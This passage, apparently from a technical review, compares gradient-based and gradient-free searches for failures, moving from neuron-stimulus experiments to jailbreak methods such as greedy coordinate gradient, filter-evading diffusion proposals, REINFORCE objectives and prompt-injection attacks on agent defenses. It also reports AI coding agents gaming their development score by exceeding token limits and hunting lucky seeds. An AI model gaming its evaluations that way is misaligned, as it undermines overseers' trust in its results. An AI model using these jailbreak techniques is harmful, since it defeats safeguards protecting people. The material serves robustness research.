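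Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched without gradients for images that made neurons fire strongly. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in six macaque monkeys. Their images came from a generator, a network trained on photographs that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 random gray textures. The monkey looked at each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded the neuron's spikes. The ten lists whose pictures drew the most spikes went into the next generation unchanged, and mutation and recombination supplied 30 new ones. Experiments ran for up to 250 generations, or one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking.

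The neurons' response to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average gains of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. Responses to a fixed set of comparison images stayed level or fell slightly over the same sessions. The best evolved image and the best natural image drew significantly different responses in 25 experiments, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of them. At one site where natural images did slightly better, the neuron responded most to photographs of an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown.

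A session of 40 images over 250 generations allows at most 10,000 presentations. Measuring the slope for each of the 4,096 numbers, one at a time, would take more than 4,000 presentations per gradient, so the session would allow only two steps. A genetic algorithm can use every presentation to guide its search.

Noise can also hurt searches that rely on measured slopes. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tried the same method on units in artificial networks, where they could control the noise. Without noise, two methods that estimate slopes from queries beat the genetic algorithm in the later layers. With noise like a real neuron's, the simpler of the two did worse than the genetic algorithm in every layer tested and often failed to find a good image.

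Much of the success came from the generator, because a good choice of what to vary can make up for a lot of missing gradient information. When Xiao and Kreiman had the algorithm adjust pixels directly, it did poorly on most layers. With the generator, 10,000 presentations were enough to beat the best of 1.4 million photographs. For a unit trained to recognize goldfish, the best photograph produced an activation of 40.55, and the evolved image produced 72.42.

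Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) used a surrogate model instead. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed the same images to animals and to an image-recognition network. They then matched neurons in area V4, a middle stage of the visual system, to nodes in the network, 5 to 40 neurons at a time. The network could then predict how each neuron would respond to a new image. Xiao and Kreiman describe the next step in this approach as ordinary white-box search, in which the researcher builds an image by following the gradient of the predicted response.

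The images made the real target neurons about 40% more active on average than natural images of the kind used to train the network. The team also tried the harder task of activating one neuron while keeping its neighbors quiet, and succeeded for most of the neurons they tested, with little increase in activity nearby. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that only trained networks allow gradient search, because the gradient of a network similar to the brain was good enough to control the brain's neurons, even though nobody could differentiate the brain itself.

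The two experiments don't show which route is better, because they used different brain areas and different natural images for comparison. According to Xiao and Kreiman, a fitted surrogate allows unlimited queries and efficient optimization, but a direct search isn't affected by a surrogate's errors. They suggest combining the two.

In the mouse brain, as in an image classifier, the response to a changed image depends on the direction of the change. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers constructed the image that most excited each neuron, along with different images meant to keep the neuron nearly as active. For comparison, they altered the best image in random directions, by less than its distance from any of the alternatives. These randomly altered images drove the neurons only 55% as strongly as the alternatives did.

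### What a surrogate leaves out

A surrogate model's gradient measures how the surrogate responds to changes, which may differ from how the real system responds. Suppose someone had modeled Thompson's circuit from its wiring diagram. The unconnected cells would have a gradient of exactly zero in that model, so a gradient search would wrongly treat them as irrelevant. If the model had no input for temperature, the search couldn't find failures caused by temperature either. More optimization wouldn't reveal these failures, because the model leaves out the effects that cause them.

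Even a surrogate that covers the right inputs can be wrong about unusual ones, which search tends to produce. MIT News reports that the model in the V4 experiment was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) examines this gap neuron by neuron, using V4 recordings from three monkeys. On natural images, the correlation between a standard image network's predictions and the measured responses was above 0.6 for 85% of the neurons and below 0.4 for none. On synthetic images, it was above 0.6 for 38% and below 0.4 for 40%.

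When Ren and Bashivan fitted the surrogate to synthetic images alone, its predictions for synthetic images improved, but almost none of that ability carried over to natural ones. Choosing a network that was better at recognizing unusual pictures didn't reliably improve generalization to synthetic images. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes often generalized better to them, though the most resistant networks were not consistently the best.

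The clearest measurement of how much an imperfect gradient hurts training comes from physics. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) trained physical objects to act as neural networks. In one experiment, they encoded a spoken vowel in the spectrum of a laser pulse, sent the pulse through a crystal that changes its color, measured the output, and used that measurement to shape the next pulse. After five passes, the final spectrum indicated which of seven vowels had been spoken. About 250 adjustable pulse settings served as the weights.

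Nobody can run a backward pass through a crystal, so Wright and colleagues fitted a differentiable digital model to it. Settings trained entirely in that model reached only about 40% accuracy on the real apparatus, because small errors compounded from one pass to the next. This was despite the team considering the model remarkably accurate and the model reproducing even the noise. They then ran the real apparatus forward at each training step, measured its actual error, and used the digital model only to estimate which way to adjust the settings. This change alone raised accuracy to 93%.

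The same method worked on a vibrating metal plate, which classified handwritten digits with 87% accuracy, and on a simple transistor circuit, which reached 93%. Athalye's group got past the filters in image defenses in much the same way. Because each step uses the system's real output, errors in the slopes don't build up unnoticed.

Wright and colleagues used estimated slopes to train their devices, not to look for failures. But the laser pulse carries both the input and the adjustable settings, so a tester could presumably hold the settings fixed and use the same estimated slopes to search for a vowel that the device gets wrong.

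### Surrogates in failure testing

Engineers who test robots and vehicles use surrogates to look for failures, mostly to save simulator time. *DreamTest* (2026) describes the usual method, which uses fast predictions to pick the most promising tests and runs only those in the simulator. Its surrogate learns from the log of an AI agent's training. Given a test setup, the model predicts what the agent will see, what it will do next and whether it will fail, and a search uses those predictions to score the setup. The search can use the model this way without computing its gradient.

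*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) learns which environments and system behaviors occur together, then steers the generation of new examples toward ones that end in failure. In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure when each exact check involves physical equations that take a lot of computation to solve. They fit a surrogate model to some of the checks and use it in place of the rest.

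*Estimating Inconsistency Response Surfaces under Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical System Development* (2026) compares methods of searching for repairs rather than failures, specifically small design changes that would remove inconsistencies. Following a surrogate model's gradient took about 30 milliseconds. An evolutionary search that used a slower, more accurate estimate took over 10 seconds and found slightly better repairs. A third search, which measured slopes by making small changes to the design, started in a poor direction and then overshot.

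Most of this work uses a surrogate that imitates a simulator, which in turn imitates the physical machine, so a failure can be lost at either step. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by testing the target system together with a proxy that is easier to run. In one robotics task, it fitted surrogates to 10 random trials and then chose 60 more. One of the failures it found occurred only on the target, so testing the proxy alone would have missed it. In another task, a four-legged robot failed when told to move fast, because it came too close to the boxes around its area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it.

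### How much of the advantage is one of kind

A trained network's weights and code are the system that runs, so their gradient is the gradient of the system under test. The gradient for a neuron, an enzyme or a laser experiment always comes from a model of it. This is a difference in kind, but it is narrower than the claim that evolved designs have no gradient search at all, which the V4 experiment alone refutes.

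The rest of the advantage is in effort and accuracy, and its size varies widely. For an evolved formula, it is zero. For the laser experiment, it depended on how the researchers used their model, since checking every step on the real apparatus raised the figure from 40% to 93%. For a neuron, a tester without the gradient can still find a very strong stimulus in an afternoon, but only for one neuron at a time and using a generator already trained on a million photographs.

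Checking a model against the real system corrects errors only in the conditions that somebody tries. Thompson discovered the effect of heat because he thought to hold a lamp near the chip. A network's gradient covers every number in its input, including ones that no tester would have thought to change, but it covers nothing beyond that input. If a company puts a network behind a filter or connects it to other software, a tester who differentiates only the network is again working with a model of the whole system.

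## Whether gradients guide a search over words

A tester with a language model's weights can compute exact gradients with respect to the numbers that represent a prompt. But a search over text has to replace whole tokens, and gradients only roughly predict the effect of a replacement. They have still helped in practice, though how much depends on how hard the target is and how the search uses them.

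### Predicting the effect of a swap

A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the row for each token in the prompt and computes everything else from those rows. A backward pass gives the slope of the loss for each number in a row. To estimate what would happen if a new token replaced the old one, the tester multiplies each slope by the change in the corresponding number and adds up the results:

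predicted change in loss = g · (e_new − e_old)

Here g is the list of slopes at that position, and e_new and e_old are the rows for the two tokens. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planted documents that mislead AI search systems, explains that the search uses an estimate because an exact calculation would require running the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

A tester can get the same ranking from one-hot vectors, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains in a study of prompts that excite a chosen internal feature. A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the table of rows selects the same row as a lookup would, but the multiplication can be differentiated with respect to the vector. The resulting gradient has an entry for every token, so one backward pass scores every possible swap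 at every position.

These scores are calculated as if the loss kept changing at its current rate all the way from the old token to the new one. Projected gradient descent uses the same approximation for images, but only over a small step, after which it recomputes the slopes, whereas a token swap covers the whole distance at once.

Some methods search freely over the numbers that represent tokens, or over blends of several tokens, and convert the result to actual tokens during the search or at the end. The conversion can undo much of what the search achieved.

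### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It adds 20 tokens to the end of a user's request and improves them one swap at a time:

1. Choose a target string. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's reply begins with that string. For requests that a model would refuse, Zou and colleagues used an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that starts this way usually carries on. (Other objectives are possible, such as a second model's verdict on the reply.)
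2. Run the model forward and backward once to get the one-hot gradient at each of the 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that the gradient ranks highest. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest true loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 500 rounds are complete.

One round is easy to follow in a toy model. Suppose the vocabulary has five words and the model represents each by a single number: "stone" is −1, "leaf" is 0, "sea" is 1, "sky" is 2 and "noon" is 5. The prompt is "leaf leaf", and the tester wants the next word to be "blue". The model's score for "blue" is

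s = −5 + x − x²/4 + y/10

where x is the number for the first word and y the number for the second. The probability of "blue" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With x and y both at 0, this probability is about 0.7% and the loss is 5.01.

The slope of the loss is −0.993 for x and −0.099 for y. The tester multiplies these slopes by each word's number to predict the effect of every swap. If the shortlist holds two words per position, it contains "noon" and "sky" for both, and the tester then computes the true loss for all four swaps.

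| Swap | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| "noon" in first position | 0.04 | 6.25 |
| "sky" in first position | 3.02 | 4.02 |
| "noon" in second position | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| "sky" in second position | 4.81 | 4.81 |

Putting "noon" in the first position makes the loss worse, although the gradient ranks this swap well ahead of everything else and predicts near-certain success. The x² term has no slope at x = 0, so it doesn't affect the gradient there, but by x = 5 it outweighs the gain from the x term. Computing the true loss reveals this error, and the search instead puts "sky" in the first position, which raises the probability of "blue" to 1.8%.

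The check can't recover a good swap that was left off the shortlist. Putting "sea" in the first position would give a true loss of 4.26, the second-best result of all eight possible swaps, but "sea" wasn't on the shortlist.

AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical to greedy coordinate gradient, except that it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. In the toy model, if it happened to pick the second position, the loss would be left at 4.51. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per round and tried to make two small chatbots with public weights output exact strings. Greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. PEZ and GBDA, two methods that delay the conversion to tokens, never succeeded. All four methods had the same gradients available, so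 the differences came from how each one used them.

### How little of the space a search covers

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. A standard run tests 256,000 candidates, or about one in 4 × 10⁹⁴. In each round, the method tests 512 of about two million possible swaps.

A search can succeed while covering very little of the space. Projected gradient descent works very well, though it visits a negligible share of the images within its limit. Solutions may also be plentiful. If one random prompt in a million produced the target, the space would contain 10⁹⁴ solutions. But nobody can count the solutions in a space this large, so when a search finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the search may be too weak to find failures that exist.

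### A test with known answers

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues faced this ambiguity in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), shortly before greedy coordinate gradient appeared. They tried to make three models output toxic words using GBDA and a stronger gradient method, ARCA, each of which could choose 30 tokens. When those tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. These low rates alone did not show that the training had made Vicuna robust.

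To check, they built a set of problems with known solutions. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for instance, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket. For each problem, they chose as the target a next token that only about one sequence in a million produced. The search method then had to find any sequence that produced it.

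ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Random guessing would have been competitive with both methods. If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses have about a 63% chance of including at least one that works, although they might take more computation than the gradient methods used.

Brute force had already found a solution to every problem in this test, so any failure was due to a weak search method. The result made ARCA's 8% success rate against Vicuna poor evidence that Vicuna was safe, though it didn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable. The test used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have needed too much computation, but Carlini and colleagues reasoned that methods that fail on an easy model are unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

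### Getting in through images

They then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Such a model converts an image into lists of numbers like those it uses for tokens, and the language model processes both together. Every step from pixel to output has a usable gradient, so ordinary projected gradient descent works. The attack started from random noise, took at most 500 steps, and had no practical limit on how far it could change the image. It made every model tested produce the chosen toxic text 100% of the time.

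One of these models, MiniGPT-4, uses Vicuna as its language model with the weights unchanged. Vicuna's safety training had looked effective against text attacks but failed completely against continuous inputs.

That comparison still didn't prove that a text prompt could do the same. An image has far more adjustable values than 30 tokens, and it can produce internal numbers that no text produces. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text search might also make such models misbehave. Greedy coordinate gradient confirmed this within the year by getting Vicuna to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests. Vicuna was just as vulnerable when ARCA scored 8%, so that low score reflected a weaker search rather than a safer model.

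### Hidden gradients and other false negatives

Athalye and colleagues had found the same confusion five years earlier, in image defenses that only hid the gradient. With text, the conversion to tokens obstructs the gradient even without a defense. Greedy coordinate gradient gets around this much as Athalye and colleagues got past non-differentiable filters. Both methods use an approximate gradient to choose a direction and the real model to measure the result.

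Random sampling found solutions to the GPT-2 problems that the gradient searches missed, which is a text version of one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues said their list might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers had started treating it as a sufficient test. Their paper studied defenses that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the list can't settle whether such a defense merely hides its gradients.

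Routine compression of a model can have a similar effect. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, ran greedy coordinate gradient on Llama-3-8B after reducing its weights to four bits each to save memory. The success rate was 0%, compared with 25% on the uncompressed model. They suspect that compression makes the gradient's predictions less accurate. A different search, which doesn't use the gradient, succeeded 85% of the time on the compressed model, so a tester who relied on greedy coordinate gradient alone would have missed these failures.

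Results also depend on where in the prompt the tokens go. Most studies put them at the end. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran greedy coordinate gradient on five models with 100 harmful requests, placing the tokens at either the beginning or the end. Neither position was better overall. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with tokens at the beginning and 45% with tokens at the end. On Mistral-7B, it succeeded 71% of the time with tokens at the beginning and 94% with tokens at the end.

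Eddoubi and colleagues then moved the finished tokens to the other end of the prompt and counted a success if either placement worked. For tokens optimized at the beginning, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Part of any such increase comes from having two tries, but the second try needed no further search. The increase was larger when the tokens came from a different model. Tokens optimized at the end of prompts for Llama-2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time in their original position and 73% when either position counted.

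### Search methods written by AI agents

By 2026 there were dozens of variants of greedy coordinate gradient, but researchers had tested most of them under different conditions, so nobody knew which was best. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the code and results of 33 earlier methods and asked them to write better search algorithms, rather than write attack prompts directly. An agent would write a new algorithm, run it, study the result and try again, for 100 rounds or more.

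Each method had the same compute budget, measured in arithmetic operations, so methods that did more work per step got fewer steps. A backward pass counted as two forward passes. To make the comparison fairer to the older methods, Panfilov and colleagues used an automatic tuner to try 100 combinations of settings for each of the best 25.

The main development task was to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, using an input of fifteen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so they test the search itself. The researchers then tried the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of carrying out a harmless instruction. The best methods written by agents succeeded on all 50 instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. The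 agents had developed their methods on smaller, unrelated models and had never worked on this task.

A second experiment shows that a search's performance on the cases used to develop it can be misleading. The goal was to get dangerous requests past an OpenAI model that screens messages for danger. The agents developed their methods on a single request, and the researchers then evaluated all the methods on 40 others.

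| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on the 40 others | Success on the 40 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (older) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC (older) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO (older) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

Of the five methods, TAO had the lowest loss on the development request but the lowest success rate on the other requests, so choosing a method by its development loss would have meant choosing the worst one. Zou and colleagues had seen something similar when they tried their prompts on models not used in the search. Success on those models rose for the first half of a run, then started to fall while the loss was still going down.

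The agents also learned to optimize for the development score itself. After about 95 versions in the first run, the agent began using more tokens than the rules allowed, searching for random seeds that happened to score well, and starting each search from the previous best answer. Its development loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on the other requests.

The random-target task could be solved by simply asking the model to repeat the ten tokens, since the input could be longer than the output. Only one agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noticed that it could write the target into the starting input, and it did so within eight attempts. Its method had a loss of 0.04 on new targets, compared with 0.26 for the best method from Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent in the study, and 2.45 for a leading older method after tuning. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the trick,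 because they wanted better search algorithms, and left it out of the main comparison. The trick was of little use elsewhere, and on Meta-SecAlign the version that used it did worse than the tuned older methods.

The 33 older methods had all missed a solution that a person might try first, even with the same models and a large compute budget. This is probably because a request to repeat something works only when most of its words are in place. A search that changes one token at a time gets little reward for the first few words, so the reward doesn't guide it to the full request. The agent could skip those intermediate steps because it understood the task.

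Panfilov and colleagues say that the agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Claude Opus 4.6's best development loss was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only greedy coordinate gradient. The new methods weren't better everywhere. On Llama-2-7B with random targets, the version that did best on Meta-SecAlign had a loss of 4.49, while greedy coordinate gradient with tuned settings reached 3.05.

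That version builds on a method that starts with blends of tokens and gradually forces each blend toward a single token. GBDA also used blends, but it never produced an exact string in Zou and colleagues' tests. The newer method's success suggests that GBDA failed because of how it searched, not because it used blends.

### What the gradient contributes

These comparisons involve whole methods, which differ in many ways at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, came closer to isolating the gradient's effect. They ran 14 methods on four recent models with public weights, using 15 harmful requests and three random starts for each, and gave every method about as much computation as one original run of greedy coordinate gradient. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

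PAL, a variant of greedy coordinate gradient, did best, with an average rank of about 3 out of 14. The original method averaged about 4.5, and RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's statistical test, two methods differ reliably if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart. The gradient therefore made PAL significantly better than RAL, but RAL was not significantly different from the original method.

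This is less surprising given how little of the search's computation goes to the gradient. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, computing the gradient takes less than one percent of a standard round, and testing 512 candidates takes the rest. A random shortlist produces more swaps that don't help, but among 512 candidates, some still will.

Random targets give a very different result. In Panfilov and colleagues' comparison, greedy coordinate gradient had an average loss of 4.43 across five models, while the four methods classed as gradient-free had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7. The four did not include RAL, and some of them ran without the handwritten templates and other aids they normally rely on. Using a gradient didn't guarantee a good result, since the worst method also used one and had an average loss of 17.8.

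Both results make sense if the gradient matters more when the target is harder to reach. A chatbot often begins its replies by agreeing to a request, so many swaps may make agreement more likely, and random tries will find some of them. But it almost never produces ten particular random tokens. Few swaps will make that output more likely, so a search needs some guidance to find them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by running the same search, with and without its gradient, on targets of increasing difficulty.

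How accurate the gradient has to be depends on whether the search checks its steps. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skipped the backward pass and predicted the gradient from the model's activations with a linear formula. They used the predicted gradient to alter the numbers that represent a prompt, without converting them back to tokens. On Qwen3-4B, one step along the predicted gradient succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the exact gradient, but the predicted method was about twelve times as fast.

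Taking more steps helped only when the gradient was exact. Ten exact steps succeeded 35.6% of the time, while ten predicted steps succeeded 3.9% of the time, less often than a single predicted step. These searches followed the gradient without checking whether the loss had actually fallen. Greedy coordinate gradient measures the true loss of every candidate it tests, so a bad prediction wastes a test but doesn't misdirect the search.

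The proposals can come from sources other than a gradient. Greedy coordinate gradient usually produces gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is under a language model. When Turbal and colleagues rejected prompts that looked less natural than 90% of ordinary users' messages, the method's success rate fell from 69% to 0% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 77% to 0% on Mistral-7B.

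Their alternative uses a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides of it. The model proposes words that would read naturally at a given position, and the search keeps those that most improve the score. The score combines the target model's probability of producing the target string with a measure of how natural the prompt looks. The tester needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights. The method succeeded on 98% of requests with Qwen and 100% with Mistral, and the filter didn't lower either figure. On Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 71%, compared with 4% for greedy coordinate gradient.

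The comparison covered only 48 requests, and it favored the new method because other AI models helped choose its final prompt from a pool of successful ones. Its prompts were also 80 tokens long, four times as long as those Zou and colleagues used. Those differences may explain some of the gap, but not why the filter stopped one method completely and had no effect on the other. The gradient ranks tokens only by their predicted effect on the loss, so it doesn't favor readable text.

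## Gradient search compared with people and AI attackers on open-ended behavior

A gradient search needs an objective that improves steadily as the model gets closer to the failure. A program can provide one when the failure is printing ten chosen tokens, because it can measure exactly whether the model printed them and how close it came. Most failures that worry developers are harder to score. An assistant might help with a crime, leak a customer's data or delete the wrong files, and it could do each in countless ways. People and language models can search without such an objective, which gives them an advantage on open-ended behavior.

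### A forced opening is only a proxy

Gradient search on chatbots usually maximizes the probability of an opening that agrees to the request. This objective is convenient because it can be computed in one forward pass, without generating a response. But a model can produce the opening without going on to fail.

Suppose a company's recipe assistant must never write poems, and a tester searches for a prompt that makes it write one. The objective is the probability that the reply opens with "Here is your poem". The search has two candidates:

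| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the chosen opening | 60% | 2% |
| Chance of a poem after that opening | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of a poem after any other opening | 1% | 40% |
| Loss on the chosen opening | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| Overall chance of a poem | 3.4% | 40.2% |

With prompt A, the assistant usually begins its reply the way the tester wants, then explains that it only does recipes. The search ranks A above prompt B because A has a much lower loss, although B is about twelve times as likely to cause the failure.

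Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show this happening in a real model. They ran greedy coordinate gradient on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google chatbot, and found a suffix that made the forced opening more than 60% likely, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly, "almost mocking the attacker". They call such an objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score doesn't reliably make the attack stronger. Even a perfect optimizer could produce a prompt that doesn't work, and a developer who saw the attack fail could greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

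### Where the chain of derivatives breaks

To score the answer itself, the tester has to let the model write it, and ordinary backpropagation can't pass through that process. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The probabilities change smoothly with the prompt, but the pick either stays the same or jumps to a different token. A 500-token answer contains 500 such picks, and each affects all the later ones.

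Agents, which are language models that act through other software, add more points where the gradient is lost. An agent writes a command, another program carries it out, and the result comes back as text. The tester can't differentiate through a program such as an email server. In a long conversation, the user's next message also depends on the model's last reply. The tester can still differentiate the computation inside the model at each step, but not the whole run.

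Nasr and colleagues faced this problem when testing for prompt injection, where an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent reads messages and uses tools. Recording only whether the agent obeyed cannot guide a search before its first success, and they found that the probability of a target string was not useful either. They therefore had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. The model writing the attacks received these ratings along with written feedback, which a gradient method cannot use.

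### Judges that reward the wrong thing

Having a model or a program judge whole answers is better than using a forced opening, but the judge's score is still a proxy. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model print a target phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repetition. This gave little evidence about the defense being tested.

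OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it trained GPT-Red, a language model that attacks its other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the target was told never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. According to the paper, the attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

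Some successful attacks also can't be reproduced with typed text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for robustness research, warns of attacks that work only when the tester feeds tokens directly to the model. This can happen when the search splits the prompt into segments, because the software that normally converts text to tokens may merge characters across a segment boundary into different tokens.

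Search makes judging errors more serious because it keeps any prompt that scores well, including those the judge scored wrongly. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as a failure. A search that tries 10,000 prompts will report about ten failures even if the model never fails. Somebody has to read the results, which removes part of the speed advantage of automatic search.

### Scoring the answers a model actually gives

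Geisler and colleagues replaced the forced opening with the average score of the model's own answers. If P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and R(y) is a judge's score for that answer, the objective is

J(x) = Σ P(y | x) · R(y), summed over all possible answers y.

In the recipe example, if a poem scores 1 and anything else scores 0, J is 0.034 for prompt A and 0.402 for prompt B, so the search would now choose B.

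This objective has a gradient even though sampling and judging don't. The score of a given answer stays the same when the prompt changes, so only P varies, and the model computes P with ordinary differentiable arithmetic. Since the slope of P equals P times the slope of log P,

∇J(x) = the average of R(y) · ∇ log P(y | x) over answers sampled from the model.

This is the REINFORCE formula, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. The tester samples some answers, has the judge score them, and uses backward passes to find how the prompt affects the probability of each answer, so there is no need to differentiate the judge.

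An average over a few samples is noisy, so Geisler and colleagues subtract from each score the mean score of the other samples. If three answers score 0, 0 and 0.9, their weights become −0.45, −0.45 and 0.9, and the search makes the third answer more likely and the other two less likely. If all three score 0, the weights are all zero and the search has no direction to follow. This is common at the start because the model nearly always refuses. They therefore adjust the mean slightly, so that the search moves away from the answers when all of them are harmless. They also add a seed answer, such as the old forced opening, as a target.

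They tested the new objective on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge. They tried it with greedy coordinate gradient and with a version of projected gradient descent adapted to text. The table gives attack success rates.

| Target model | Greedy coordinate gradient, forced opening | Greedy coordinate gradient, scored answers | Projected gradient descent, forced opening | Projected gradient descent, scored answers |
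|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Because HarmBench's judge both guided the greedy coordinate gradient search and graded its results, some of the improvement might come from fitting the search to that judge. Projected gradient descent used a different judge during the search and still gained 5 to 30 percentage points, so most of the improvement is probably real.

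The old objective was most misleading on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content. Greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 2% of requests with the forced-opening objective and 23% with the scored-answer objective. When Geisler and colleagues used harmful answers from the unprotected model as seeds, the rate rose to 50%, but this covers only the requests for which they had such an answer.

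More of this improvement may come from better scoring than from the gradient. Geisler and colleagues also tried choosing token swaps at random and using the new objective only to pick the best one. On Llama 3, this far outperformed ordinary greedy coordinate gradient. Gradient-guided swaps did better than random ones under the same scoring, so the gradient did help. But the old gradient, computed for the forced opening, worked well when they used the new objective to make the final choice.

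In principle, the formula could also handle an agent's tool calls, because it needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and a score for the outcome. But longer runs would make it harder to tell which part of the prompt led to the outcome. Geisler and colleagues tested only single answers, of at most 128 tokens during the search.

### A gradient estimated through an outside judge

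A tester can also estimate slopes by making random changes and seeing how the judge's score changes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, used this method to make models safer. Their judge was OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm, and they used the highest score. They treated the judge and the language model as black boxes, except that they could adjust the numbers representing the prompt's tokens.

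They estimated the gradient much as Uesato and colleagues had for image defenses, by adding random noise to all of those numbers at once and recording how the judge's score changed. The estimate is

g = the average of U · [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ,

where X stands for the prompt's numbers, U for the random noise, μ for the size of the noise, and Φ for the harm score of the resulting answer. Noise that raises the score counts positively and noise that lowers it counts negatively, so g points toward more harm. Saglam and Kalogerias then step in the opposite direction.

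On five models with 1 to 20 billion weights, the method removed nearly all the answers that the moderation service flagged, typically within two steps. In every case, the adjusted numbers were still closest to those of the original tokens, so the model's answer changed without any change to the prompt's wording.

A tester could reverse the sign and search for harmful answers instead. The result would be a set of numbers that no typed prompt produces, so this repair gets a gradient past the judge but still doesn't find actual words. The estimate also becomes noisier as prompts get longer, and every try requires a complete answer and a call to the judge.

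### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of search:

- *Gradients.* They ran greedy coordinate gradient in its standard form.
- *Reinforcement learning.* A language model proposed an attack, saw the reply and its score, and revised the attack over five rounds. It had 32 such sessions for each task, and training adjusted its weights to favor what had worked. It could also read the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
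- *Evolutionary search.* Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target for each scenario.
- *People.* More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

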